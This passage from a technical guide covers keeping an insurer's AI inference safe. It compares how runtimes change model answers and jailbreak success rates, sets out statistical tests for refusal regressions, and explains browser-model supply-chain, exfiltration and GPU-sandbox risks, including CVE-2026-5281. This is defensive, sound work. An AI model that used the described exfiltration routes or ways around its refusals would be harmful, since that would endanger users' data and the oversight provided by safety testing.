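An attacker could exploit the exemption for urgent fixes by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix. LiteLLM's October attacker, who had an owner's rights on GitHub, could presumably have published a convincing advisory too. Checking with an outside source helps, but there may not be one in the first few hours. This is another reason to close off the vulnerable feature first, which gives the insurer time to check the release before installing it.

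The seven-day waiting period also fails against malware that stays hidden for longer, and a patient attacker can easily wait that long. In 2024, such an attacker planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a common compression program, after spending a long time winning the maintainer's trust.

Silent fixes also remain a weakness. Three weeks is much shorter than the 65 days that Ollama's users could have waited, but someone who studies every public code change could build an attack in that time. The insurer could shorten the wait to three days for its gateway and model server, which read untrusted input, and keep seven days for the rest. It would then have less protection against attacks like the two in Woodruff's collection that lasted a week or more.

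## Checking how a model's behaviour changes with the runtime

Upgrading a runtime to fix a security flaw can change what the insurer's assistant tells people, even though the weights stay the same. So can moving to another runtime after the old one loses its maintainers. The insurer can correct changes that come from settings, but it mostly has to accept those that come from how the runtime does arithmetic. Before the new version reaches claims handlers, the insurer should check whether the assistant still answers correctly and still refuses what it used to refuse.

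### How rounding changes an answer

A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of memory, so it keeps only a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from an AI company, explains the consequences with an imaginary format that holds three significant digits. In that format, the result of 1,230 + 4 + 4 depends on the order of addition:

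- From left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again.
- With the small numbers first, 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Number formats used in practice hold more digits, but a language model adds thousands of products to compute each number, and the result of every addition can be rounded. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in different orders and got 102 different totals.

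A graphics processor splits a long sum among its cores and then combines the partial results. The split depends on the chip, the routine and the number of requests in the batch, so two runtimes, or two versions of one runtime, may add the same numbers in a different order. A single server can also give different answers at busy and quiet times. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the routines in normal use are not affected by cores finishing in a random order, which people often blame for these differences. An identical batch on the same machine gives an identical result.

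Suppose a model has written "The policy", and its scores for the next token are 12.50 for "covers" and 12.44 for "excludes". In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers of this size are 0.0625 apart, so a rounding difference of one step can produce a tie, and two steps can put "excludes" ahead. The model then generates the rest of the answer from text that includes "excludes", so it goes on to explain an exclusion.

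Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, studied this effect by varying the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size under greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token. According to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the outputs of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, diverged within about 100 tokens on practically every problem. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 configurations, though the competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers alter the score substantially.

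### Causes that an operator can correct

Default settings can matter far more than rounding. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, list the values that three programs used for the same small Llama model when nobody specified any:

| Setting | Transformers | vLLM 0.8.5 | Ollama 0.31.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (how random the choice of token is) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
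| Top-p (choose among the likeliest tokens up to this total probability) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Top-k (choose among this many tokens) | 50 | Off | 40 |
| Repetition penalty (1.0 means none) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 20 | 16 | No limit |

The limit on output length alone can invalidate a test. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave one model 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut off every answer, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

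The chat template can differ too, and a missing or extra marker between speakers' turns gives the model a prompt unlike those in its training. Tokenisation can also differ if two programs implement it separately.

Many operators compress a model's weights to save memory, storing each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The effect on accuracy depends on the method. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions and found that a 4-bit version lost 1.73 percentage points of accuracy, while an 8-bit version lost nothing measurable. An operator who changes runtime and downloads a differently compressed file at the same time can't tell which change affected the model's behaviour.

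### The Silent Hyperparameter

In the most thorough comparison of runtimes, *The Silent Hyperparameter* (May 2026), Pape, Evertz and Schönherr ran five open models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's Transformers as the reference. They used the same type of GPU, 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time. They applied each model's chat template themselves so that the runtimes could not format the prompts differently. They repeated every test with twelve random seeds, but most of the seeds gave exactly the same score because decoding was greedy, so the repetitions are little guide to how the models would do on other questions.

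The table gives the six programs' lowest and highest scores on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and the spread of their scores on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| Model | GSM8K lowest | GSM8K highest | GSM8K spread (points) | GPQA spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.45% | 90.83% | 0.38 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30% | 84.53% | 10.24 | 3.54 |
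| Qwen3 30B | 91.72% | 91.81% | 0.09 | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.87% | 78.47% | 16.60 | 8.59 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.01% | 94.39% | 0.38 | 3.45 |

Ollama had the lowest GSM8K score for both models whose scores varied widely between runtimes. On the DeepSeek model, Ollama's final answer differed from the reference on 27% of the problems. Greedy decoding can make this model repeat itself, but the spread between runtimes was almost as large, 16.3 points, at a temperature of 0.7.

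Better defaults would remove most of the 16.60-point gap. Ollama added a start-of-text token to prompts that already had one, even in the mode meant to leave prompts unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which suits arithmetic poorly because the working has to repeat the same numbers. Turning off the penalty raised the DeepSeek score from 61.87% to 73.54%. Removing the extra token instead raised it to 69.22%. These gains add up to 19 points, more than the whole gap, so the effects of the two faults probably overlap. LMDeploy inserted the same token, and removing it there raised the score from 73.54% to 78.24%. With that correction, the scores of all the programs except Ollama are within 0.23 points of each other, or three problems out of 1,319.

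The remaining differences come from the arithmetic and follow no consistent direction. On GPQA, turning off Ollama's reuse of stored results for shared prompt beginnings raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points, a net change of seven questions out of 198. Changing how LMDeploy breaks exact ties between tokens lowered the score by the same amount.

Pape and colleagues also measured how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, succeeded against two of the models. The success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 2% on every runtime. Against the DeepSeek model, it ranged from 42.9% on Ollama to 51.8% on vLLM. The DeepSeek model may have been less able to produce harmful answers on Ollama, rather than safer, since it was also much worse at mathematics there.

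Pape and colleagues tested their corrections only on mathematics and science questions, so it is unclear how much of the 8.9 points better defaults would remove. Even without Ollama and LMDeploy, the two programs with the extra token, a gap of 4.7 points remains between SGLang and vLLM. But the standard version of this jailbreak test has only 100 harmful requests, and running them twelve times doesn't produce 1,200 independent results. A gap of about five requests justifies further testing but doesn't yet prove that one runtime is less safe.

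### Smaller models and smaller changes

In August 2026, Masoudian and colleagues compared five ways of running three models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Three used Transformers, either directly, through Hugging Face's "pipeline" wrapper, or through LangChain, a toolkit for building applications. The other two were vLLM and Ollama. Ollama loaded its own converted copy of each model, whose weights differed from those the others used, so its results combine the effects of the runtime and the conversion.

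With greedy decoding, Llama's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 differed from those from direct calls by an average of 0.055 on Ollama, but Gemma's differed by no more than 0.010 on any program. LangChain changed Llama's scores by 0.049 even though it used the same loaded model, so the difference came from how it built the prompt. Masoudian and colleagues estimate that about 39% of the variation a user would see with default settings comes from the choice of program, and the rest from random sampling and differing defaults.

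The 39% may be too high. On vLLM, only Qwen differed noticeably from the direct calls, and the paper attributes this to vLLM's arithmetic. But Qwen is also the only one of the three models with a repetition penalty in its own configuration, which Transformers uses and vLLM's defaults omit. The paper's list of settings for the greedy test doesn't mention the penalty. In another test that set the same penalty for every program, Qwen's average difference on factual questions fell by more than half. The missing penalty is therefore a plausible explanation for Qwen's result in the greedy test.

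Verma tested a much smaller change, within a single runtime. vLLM can compute attention with either of two libraries, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, which implement the same formula. On 256 mathematics problems, switching between them changed the text of 52% to 55% of Qwen3-8B's answers, 39% of a Llama model's and 43% of a Mistral model's. Repeating the Qwen test without switching changed fewer than 1%, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the result. When the output limit was long enough for Qwen to finish its answers, it scored 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a difference of about six problems. A new vLLM version that selects a different attention library could change the wording of half the insurer's answers without making them noticeably better or worse.

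### What a safety test covers

A safety test shows how a model behaves on the runtime, version and settings used in the test. If a model's developer reports that it refused 98% of harmful requests, that figure describes the developer's setup, and an insurer running the model has to check its own. Often the insurer can't find out what the developer's setup was. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 research papers that ran open models but linked to no code, and only 36% named the runtime.

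Models that a provider hosts have the same problem, and the customer can't pin the version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but the one it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure may have caused the failure, although ordinary variation between answers could also explain a single failure.

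### Whether the differences are harmless noise

Many engineers would say that most of these differences are harmless because a reworded answer is usually just as good, and the data on average scores largely support them. Kübler and colleagues tested four changes that in theory should have no effect: repeating the same run, replacing vLLM with Transformers, using one graphics processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the four cases. Verma found that turning on prefix caching changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers but barely changed average accuracy.

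Individual answers can change even when the average doesn't. In Verma's caching test, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the problems went from right to wrong, while a similar or slightly larger number went from wrong to right. In 10,000 claims of similar difficulty, that would mean 110 to 200 new mistakes. However, repeating a run in Kübler and colleagues' study changed the result on 1.3% of questions, which means many such mistakes would occur without any upgrade. The insurer needs somebody to check claim totals whichever version it runs.

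Treating every difference as noise would also hide real faults. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% on vLLM, against 57.2% for the uncompressed model. The same file did much better in Transformers, which suggests a bug in vLLM. An option that stores the model's intermediate results in 8 bits lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 0.79 points, but with so many questions, a drop of that size was very unlikely to be chance. A rule that ignored differences below two points would have missed it.

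So far, the objection mostly holds for average ability when the settings match, but it is wrong about mismatched settings and bugs. Neither study measured refusals with harmful requests, and there is too little evidence to say whether the objection holds for them.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the insurer wants to detect a change in jailbreak success as large as the one between Ollama and vLLM, from 42.9% to 51.8%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change. If each version gets its own separate set of prompts, the number needed per version is

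n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The result is 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.0079, or about 490 prompts per version. They have to be independent, so twelve rewordings of one harmful request don't count as twelve prompts.

Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces the number, because some prompts are easy to refuse and others hard, and pairing removes that source of variation. Kübler and colleagues show that the uncertainty then depends on f, the share of prompts on which the two versions give different results. For a change of size d, the number of prompts is approximately

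n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f ÷ d².

| Share of prompts with different results (f) | Prompts needed to detect 8.9 points |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 100 |
| 20% | About 200 |
| 30% | About 300 |
| 50% | About 500 |

At 50%, pairing saves nothing, because two versions with unrelated results would also differ about half the time. The insurer doesn't know f in advance, so it can run 100 prompts first, estimate f, and add more if necessary.

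The paired results also need a paired test. Suppose the old version complies with 90 of 200 harmful prompts and the new one with 106. A test that treats these totals as coming from separate sets of prompts would find that a difference this large arises by chance about 11% of the time, so the insurer might approve the upgrade. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the versions disagree. Suppose the new version complied with 26 that the old one refused, and refused 10 that the old one complied with. If neither version were worse, those 36 prompts should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 10 would then have a probability of about 1%, so the new version is probably worse.

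Detecting the same proportional increase takes more prompts when failures are rarer. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, the insurer would need about 1,140 separate prompts per version.

### Accepting a new version

1. **Record the whole configuration.** Besides what the inventory already holds, this means the attention library, the type of graphics processor, the number format, the chat template, the caching options and every sampling setting. Set the sampling values explicitly, so that a new default can't change them.

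2. **Choose the prompts before the upgrade.** Use real requests with personal details removed, questions with known answers, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look suspicious. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including past failures, keeping the set fixed, and looking for new errors or weaker refusals instead of demanding identical text.

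3. **Compare the prompts as tokens.** Have both versions convert the same conversations and compare the results, including anything the runtime adds afterwards. An extra start token makes the prompt one token longer. Correct any difference before going on.

4. **Compare log-probabilities.** Give both versions the same prompts followed by the same fixed answers, and record the logarithm of the probability that each version assigns to each token of the answer. Square the differences, average them and take the square root. In Pape and colleagues' tests, most runtimes stayed below 0.01 on this measure, while 0.1 means that probabilities typically differ by about 10%. Run the old version twice, under light and heavy load, to learn how much it varies by itself. Investigate a high value, but don't treat a low one as a pass. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version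 Updates* (2026) found that when developers update a model, no single measure of this kind predicts which answers will get worse.

5. **Test ability.** Allow enough tokens for complete answers and use the same scoring program for both versions. Verma scored one fixed set of answers with three programs for finding the final number, and the results ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Apply McNemar's test to the paired results.

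6. **Test refusals in both directions.** Count harmful requests that the assistant now answers and reasonable ones that it now refuses. Decide beforehand how large a change is acceptable, and run the tests with the temperature and load of the real service.

7. **Introduce the new version gradually.** *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes how Alibaba does this with its own inference runtime, which serves more than 6,000 business units. After passing fixed tests, a new version receives a limited share of real traffic, and engineers compare its errors, abnormal outputs and speed with those of the current version. A problem pauses the rollout and can send users back to the old version.

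An urgent security fix does not leave time for all of this. The insurer can do the first four steps and a short refusal test on the same day, and finish the rest while the new version is running. If the new version then fails, it is usually safer to keep the fix and have a person check the affected kinds of answer until the insurer finds the cause.

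## Running models in a web page: the code and files the page delivers

Suppose the insurer adds a web page where claimants dictate an account of an accident, and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, transcribes it on their own devices. The insurer then has no model server to protect, but it has to deliver a runtime and a model to every visitor's browser, and most of those files normally come from other companies.

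### What the browser downloads

Transformers.js, a JavaScript library from Hugging Face, lets a developer build such a page in a few lines of code. *Experimenting with the proposed Cross-Origin Storage API in Transformers.js* (Steiner, 2026) shows where the files come from. The browser gets the library from jsDelivr, a free public network of servers that distributes JavaScript packages. The library then fetches its inference runtime, ONNX Runtime Web, from jsDelivr as a JavaScript loader and a WebAssembly file of about 4.7 MB. The model comes from Hugging Face. Steiner's demonstration with a small Whisper model took up 177 MB, while *The Web-CLI* (Gowda, 2026) gives a range of 1 GB to more than 8 GB for chat models in a browser.

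The last column of the table is reasoning from what each file does.

| File | Usual source | Who can change it | What an altered copy could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page itself | The insurer's server | The insurer and its hosting company | Anything the page can do |
| Transformers.js | jsDelivr | Hugging Face, jsDelivr | Anything the page can do |
| The runtime's loader | jsDelivr | Microsoft, jsDelivr | Anything the page can do |
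| The runtime's WebAssembly file | jsDelivr | Microsoft, jsDelivr | Read the recording and falsify the text |
| The model | Hugging Face | The model's publisher, Hugging Face | Falsify the text, or exploit a flaw in the runtime |

Steiner's page loads version 4.2.0 of Transformers.js, so a malicious release with a newer number wouldn't reach its visitors. Someone who controlled jsDelivr could still replace the file. In a similar attack in 2024, the new owner of polyfill.io, a domain from which more than 100,000 sites loaded a script, began serving malicious code. The model is less well protected because the page loads it from the repository's "main" branch, so new visitors get any change the publisher makes there.

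Developers using WebLLM, a library for running chat models in the browser, specify a model's weights and its compiled WebAssembly library separately, according to MLC LLM's *WebLLM Javascript SDK*. The weights usually come from Hugging Face and the compiled library from GitHub.

Some pages now download programs for the graphics processor as well. Hugging Face's *Introducing @huggingface/kernels* (2026) describes a library that fetches such programs, 207 so far, while the page is running. A developer who asks for version 1 of a program fixes only how the page calls it, so the program itself can still change.

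### Why a browser update does not fix the runtime

A browser update repairs the browser's own code, including the part that executes WebAssembly. It does not update ONNX Runtime Web, because each site that uses it ships its own copy. If that copy is outdated, a visitor's only protection is to avoid the site.

After Microsoft fixes ONNX Runtime, Hugging Face has to put the new version into Transformers.js, and the insurer has to adopt that release. Transformers.js 4.2.0 loads a default runtime, which in Steiner's example was a development build from 16 April 2026. The insurer can override this default, but it should choose the replacement address carefully. ONNX Runtime's deployment guide gives an example address for the latest development version. A page that used this address would have almost no version lag, but its visitors would be running code that nobody at the insurer had tested.

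The insurer's scanner won't warn about any of this if the page fetches the runtime from jsDelivr, because no package is installed on the insurer's machines. Somebody has to add these files to the inventory by hand.

### What WebAssembly confines

ONNX Runtime is largely written in C++, and Hugging Face's *Transformers.js v4 Preview* (2026) announced a new WebGPU runtime in the same language. Memory errors are common in C++ code, but a page runs this code as WebAssembly. The browser gives the program one block of memory and checks every read and write against the block's limits. The program's instructions are outside the block, so an overflow can't rewrite them. The program can't open a file or a network connection by itself, and can only call functions that the page's JavaScript has given it.

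There is much less protection inside the block, where an overflow can still damage neighbouring data, such as the text of a transcript. Gowda writes that the engine has no network access, but also that a malicious WebAssembly file could send data out through browser interfaces. Both statements can be true, because network access depends on which functions the loader supplies. If the attacker has also replaced the loader, the confinement no longer protects the page's data.

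Two ONNX Runtime flaws from early 2026 show which server risks also apply to a web page. No one has published a browser test of either flaw, so the conclusions about web pages are partly inferred.

ONNX Runtime's *Fix out-of-bounds read vulnerability in ArrayFeatureExtractor* (2026) fixes a flaw in an operator, or single step of a model, that picks values from a list by position. The code rejected positions beyond the end of the list but accepted negative ones, so a request for position −10 read and returned memory from before the start of the list. On a shared server, a user who could choose the positions might receive fragments of other people's data.

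In a web page, the same flaw could expose only the runtime's own memory. That memory would contain the model, the visitor's recording and earlier results, but not other tabs, saved passwords or files on the device. The page already has most of this data, so the flaw matters mainly if the output goes to someone else. For example, a page might run two models in one copy of the runtime and send the second model's results to an outside company. A malicious second model could then include pieces of the first model's input in those results. All this assumes that the web version of the runtime includes the faulty operator, which none of the published advisories confirms.

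The other flaw was in how ONNX Runtime loaded weights from separate files. An ONNX file can't exceed 2 GB, so a larger model keeps its weights in separate files and records their relative paths. ONNX Runtime did not check whether those paths stayed inside the model's folder, so a malicious model could make a server load any file the runtime was allowed to read. *Address security issue of loading arbitrary files as external data* (yuslepukhin, 2025) rejects paths that lead outside the folder. It also stopped some legitimate models from loading, because Hugging Face's download folder uses links to files stored elsewhere. Users asked for a way to relax the check, and yuslepukhin offered to consider a list of allowed folders but ruled out removing the fix. A follow-up by ONNX Runtime (2026) covered models loaded from memory, which the first fix had missed.

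This flaw almost certainly can't reach a visitor's files. ONNX Runtime's *[js] enable external data loading for ort-web* explains that a browser has no file system for the runtime to search, so the page has to list the weight files and load them beforehand. ONNX Runtime 1.27.0's source code gives the model access only to the files on that list. ONNX Runtime's *Cleanup external data path validation* even skips the path check in WebAssembly versions without a file system. At worst, a malicious model could probably read another weight file the page had loaded for it.

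A related weakness would carry over to a web page, though. When ONNX Runtime's developers extended the path check to sparse tensors, a compact way of storing weights that are mostly zero, they noted that a model with sparse tensors could still trigger reads from arbitrary memory addresses. They left that problem for a separate fix. In a page, the reads would again stay inside the runtime's block of memory.

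The advisories for the two flaws don't help much with web pages because neither lists onnxruntime-web, the JavaScript package. Aikido's *onnxruntime-c is vulnerable to Out-of-bound read* (2026) lists a package for Apple's Swift language, fixed in version 1.24.2, and its *Microsoft.ML.OnnxRuntime is vulnerable to Path Traversal* (2026) lists one for Microsoft's .NET, fixed in 1.24.1. A scanner that matched package names would therefore report neither flaw, even if the insurer had installed onnxruntime-web properly.

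### Checking the files

The insurer can copy every file to its own server so that visitors no longer download anything from jsDelivr or Hugging Face. Transformers.js uses outside servers for convenience. Developers "should probably self-host" the WebAssembly files, according to a comment in *Check for existence of `onnx_env.wasm` before updating wasmPaths*, an older change to the library. The drawback is that the insurer would have to pay for the traffic, which would be about 1.8 terabytes for 10,000 first visits at 177 MB each.

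If some files have to stay on outside servers, the page can check their hashes. Subresource integrity is a browser feature for this. The developer writes the expected hash into the page, and the browser refuses a script whose contents don't match. W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, defines the check for script and link elements in the page. It has several gaps when the page runs a model:

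- The hash on Transformers.js covers only that file. It does not cover the loader, the WebAssembly file and the weights, which the library requests later.
- A server can send an Integrity-Policy header that blocks scripts without a hash. The policy covers only scripts and style sheets, and it lets through scripts that run from an address the page has created in its own memory. ONNX Runtime sometimes downloads its loader as data and runs it from such an address.
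- If the developer mistypes the name of the hash algorithm, the browser ignores the hash and accepts any file.
- Someone who can change the page can also change the hashes in it.

The developer can use JavaScript to check the remaining files. According to SitePoint, a site for web developers, the browser's fetch function can check any kind of file against an expected hash. Hugging Face's *env* describes a setting that replaces the function Transformers.js uses for downloads. The insurer could supply a replacement that looks up the expected hash for each address in a list and refuses any address that isn't there.

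Very large weights are harder to check because the browser's standard hashing function needs the whole file in memory at once. ONNX Runtime's *Working with Large Models* puts Chrome's limit for a single block of memory at about 2 GB. A tool listed on Ecosyste.ms avoids this limit by checking a file in pieces. PkgStats describes an add-on for WebLLM that checks files before putting them into WebLLM's cache. Both would help, but an add-on from a little-known developer can do anything the page can do, so the insurer should read its code before using it.

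Steiner writes that most sites have no practical way to check the weights they receive. The storage system he proposes would let sites share large files and verify each file's hash when a site stores it. No browser had built it in as of June 2026. The trial version in Transformers.js gets the expected hash from Hugging Face, so it would not detect that an attacker had changed the model there, because the hash would change too.

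Hash checks at download also miss files already on the device. Transformers.js keeps the model and the runtime in the browser's cache to speed up later visits, so cleaning the server doesn't remove a malicious file that a visitor has already downloaded. A hostile script on the insurer's site could also replace a cached file after the check. The insurer should use a new cache name for each release, delete the old cache, and check small files such as the loader each time the page reads them. Browsers keep each site's cache separate, so an unrelated site can't tamper with the insurer's copy.

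### Whether the recording stays private

Gowda argues that running a tool in the browser makes privacy a technical property instead of a promise. The paper describes four browser tools, including one for transcription with Whisper, and uses the term "zero egress" to mean that user data never leaves the device. Gowda ran every function of the video-editing tool while watching the browser's network requests, and saw none during processing.

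This is good evidence about that version of the tool on that day. It doesn't show that anything would have prevented a request, and Gowda acknowledges that the page could send data if it contained code to do so. Malicious code could wait a week, or act only on some visitors' devices. A script could also save the recording while the device was offline and send it once the device was online again, which weakens Gowda's argument that a tool working offline is safer because it has no connection to misuse.

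A hostile script in the insurer's page could record from the microphone once the claimant had given permission, read the finished text, or change it before the claimant submitted it, all without attacking the model. The script might arrive in an altered library, or in an advertising or analytics tool that another department had added to the page. A browser extension with permission to read the page could do the same.

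The browser can enforce part of Gowda's promise through a content security policy, a header that lists where the page may load scripts from and which addresses the page may contact. Gowda's paper doesn't propose one. If the policy permits connections only to the insurer's own server, the browser blocks ordinary attempts to send the recording elsewhere. If it also permits Hugging Face, a malicious script could upload the recording to an account there. This is another reason for the insurer to host the files itself.

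The policy still doesn't block every way for a script to send out stolen data. A script can navigate the page to a new address that contains the stolen text. The policy's rule for connections also doesn't cover WebRTC, the browser's interface for direct links between devices.

Developers often run the model in a worker, a separate thread that keeps the page responsive. A worker can't read the page's text boxes directly, but it can make network requests and use the site's stored data, so it doesn't confine hostile code very well. A frame on a separate web address gives better protection. The insurer's main page would pass the recording to the frame and receive text back, and the frame's own policy would block outside connections. An altered runtime could still falsify the text, but it couldn't read the claimant's login or the rest of the form.

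Even without these measures, running the model locally helps because no transcription company receives the recording. But the claimant then sends the text to the insurer, so only the audio stays on the device. If the page uses the default servers, jsDelivr and Hugging Face can also see the visitor's network address and which model the browser requested. Gowda found that some developers of similar tools promise to process files locally only "where possible".

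### Releasing the dictation page

1. Open the page in a new browser profile and record every request, including the host, the version and the size of the file. Add these files to the inventory.
2. Choose exact versions, using a full commit identifier for the model. The runtime should be at least ONNX Runtime 1.24.2, and the insurer should search for later advisories under all of the runtime's package names.
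3. Copy the files to the insurer's server. In Transformers.js, turn off allowRemoteModels, turn on allowLocalModels, which is off by default in browsers, and set wasmPaths to the folder with the runtime.
4. Add the hashes, then change one byte in a test copy of each file. The page should refuse all of them.
5. Remove every script the page doesn't need, especially analytics and advertising.
6. Set a content security policy that allows scripts and connections only from the insurer's server. It also has to allow WebAssembly explicitly. ONNX Runtime's *The ‘env’ Flags and Session Options* warns that a policy may block the runtime's proxy worker, so use an ordinary worker file instead of loosening the policy.
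7. Test the policy by trying to contact an outside address from the page. A refusal shows that the browser enforces the rule, whereas an empty list of requests shows only that nothing tried.
8. Transcribe a fixed set of recordings and compare the results with the previous release.
9. Give the cache a new name, delete the old one, and check that a returning visitor receives the new files. If the page works offline, check this with the installed version too, because it may keep showing the old page.
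10. Prepare a switch that turns off dictation and leaves an ordinary text box. If a serious flaw appears, the insurer can use the switch at once and repair the page afterwards.

### Models built into the browser

Some browsers come with a runtime and models of their own, which moves most of this work to the browser maker. Mozilla's *Models management* describes how Firefox downloads the WebAssembly runtime from Mozilla, reads a list that names the model and revision for each task, and stores the model on the device. When Mozilla puts a new revision on the list, Firefox downloads it without a browser update. Mozilla can therefore repair a flaw for all its users without waiting for thousands of websites to update.

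Firefox uses these models mainly for its own features, but Chrome also lets web pages call a built-in model for tasks such as summarising text. A page that does so delivers no runtime or weights, so the insurer has far fewer files to check. However, the browser maker can change the model at any time, so the insurer can't test a release and then keep it fixed. Visitors with different browsers may also get different answers. The insurer and its visitors depend on the browser maker's delivery system, but anyone who uses the browser already does.

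Even with a built-in model, a hostile script on the page can read what the visitor enters and what the model returns, so the insurer would still need the content security policy and a page without unnecessary scripts.

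## Running models in a web page: what graphics access exposes

If the insurer's dictation page runs Whisper through WebGPU, the work leaves the block of memory that confines WebAssembly and goes to the visitor's graphics processor. It passes first through a browser process with more rights than the page, then through the chip maker's driver. A flaw along this route can let a hostile page escape its confinement. Even without a flaw, a page can learn about the device from how the graphics processor responds.

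### From the page to the graphics processor

Suppose the page needs to multiply two large tables of numbers.

1. **The page makes a request.** Its JavaScript supplies the numbers and a shader, a small program for the graphics processor. This code comes from the insurer and its suppliers, and it runs in the page's own process, which browser engineers call the renderer process. The browser maker's sandbox keeps that process away from the visitor's files and, for the most part, from other sites' data.
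2. **The browser passes the request on.** The page's process can't use the graphics processor directly. Chromium's *WebGPU Technical Report*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that part of a library called Dawn turns each request into bytes and sends them to a separate GPU process. This step guards the border between the two processes, so the GPU process has to treat every message as possibly hostile.
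3. **The GPU process checks and translates the request.** The rest of Dawn checks, among other things, that the shader can't read or write outside the memory the page has set aside for it. It then translates the request for the device's own graphics system, such as Direct3D on Windows or Metal on a Mac. Google leads the work on Dawn, which Edge, Brave and Vivaldi also use. Firefox uses wgpu, an open-source library written in Rust, and Safari uses Apple's own software.
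4. **The driver runs the shader.** The driver and the operating system keep different programs' graphics memory apart. On most Windows PCs the driver comes from NVIDIA, AMD or Intel, so a browser update doesn't repair it.

The third step is the most attractive to an attacker, for several reasons given in Chromium's *Why Graphics?*. Web pages can reach many of the GPU process's functions by default, and most of the code is in error-prone C++. The process also has to communicate with the operating system's kernel driver, which limits how tightly Chromium's developers can confine it, and it loads other companies' code into its memory. Rust prevents most memory errors in wgpu itself, but Firefox still depends on the same drivers.

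### CVE-2026-5281

A program releases a block of memory when it no longer needs the contents, and may then reuse the block for something else. In a use-after-free flaw, part of the program keeps the old address and continues to use the block as if it still held the original contents. If those contents included the location of the next function to run, an attacker who gets their own data into the block at the right moment can choose what runs instead.

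CVE-2026-5281 is a flaw of this kind in Dawn. It was reported on 10 March 2026, according to Mondoo's *CHROME 2026 03 31* (2026), a copy of Google's bulletin. Google's *Chrome Releases* (2026) dates the desktop update to Tuesday 31 March. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 April and gave federal agencies until 15 April to act, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-5281* (2026). Secondary accounts are less reliable on dates. For example, The Hacker News' *New Chrome Zero-Day CVE-2026-5281 Under Active Exploitation* (2026) says Google released the fix on a Thursday.

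Google acknowledged that an exploit already existed when it released the fix, but it did not say who had used it or against whom.

According to the NVD entry, only an attacker "who had compromised the renderer process" could exploit the flaw. Such an attacker has already used another flaw to run their own code in the page's process, often one in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly. BugsToday's *Chrome Just Patched Another Zero-Day. Attackers Were Already Using It* (2026) describes an example from September, CVE-2026-85046, which let a malicious page run code inside Chrome's sandbox. Such a flaw alone leaves the attacker confined to the sandbox, but a flaw in Dawn can give them a way into the GPU process, which has more privileges.

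An attacker therefore needs two flaws, and an update that removes either one breaks the attack. Once an attacker controls the page's process, they can ignore any checks made there and send the GPU process whatever messages they like, so only checks made in the GPU process still work. The need for two flaws is no reason to postpone the update, because anyone who was attacking people with this flaw in March presumably had the other one too.

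Secondary reports often omit the condition. SC Media's *Actively exploited Chrome zero-day patched* cites NVD's description but states only that attackers could run code through a malicious page. WASOC's *Chrome Dawn Use-After-Free Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government, also omits it and lists crashes and corrupted data as the effects. CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026) includes the condition.

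The severity score also obscures this condition. Intruder's *CVE-2026-5281* (2026) shows a score of 8.8, which assumes a low-complexity attack whose damage stays within one component. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46456 · Google · Google Chrome* (2026) describes a later Dawn flaw, CVE-2026-10927, with the same condition, but its score of 8.3 assumes a high-complexity attack whose damage spreads to other components. Because the same condition was scored in two different ways, the half-point difference doesn't help an administrator judge which flaw is more urgent.

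### Later flaws in Dawn

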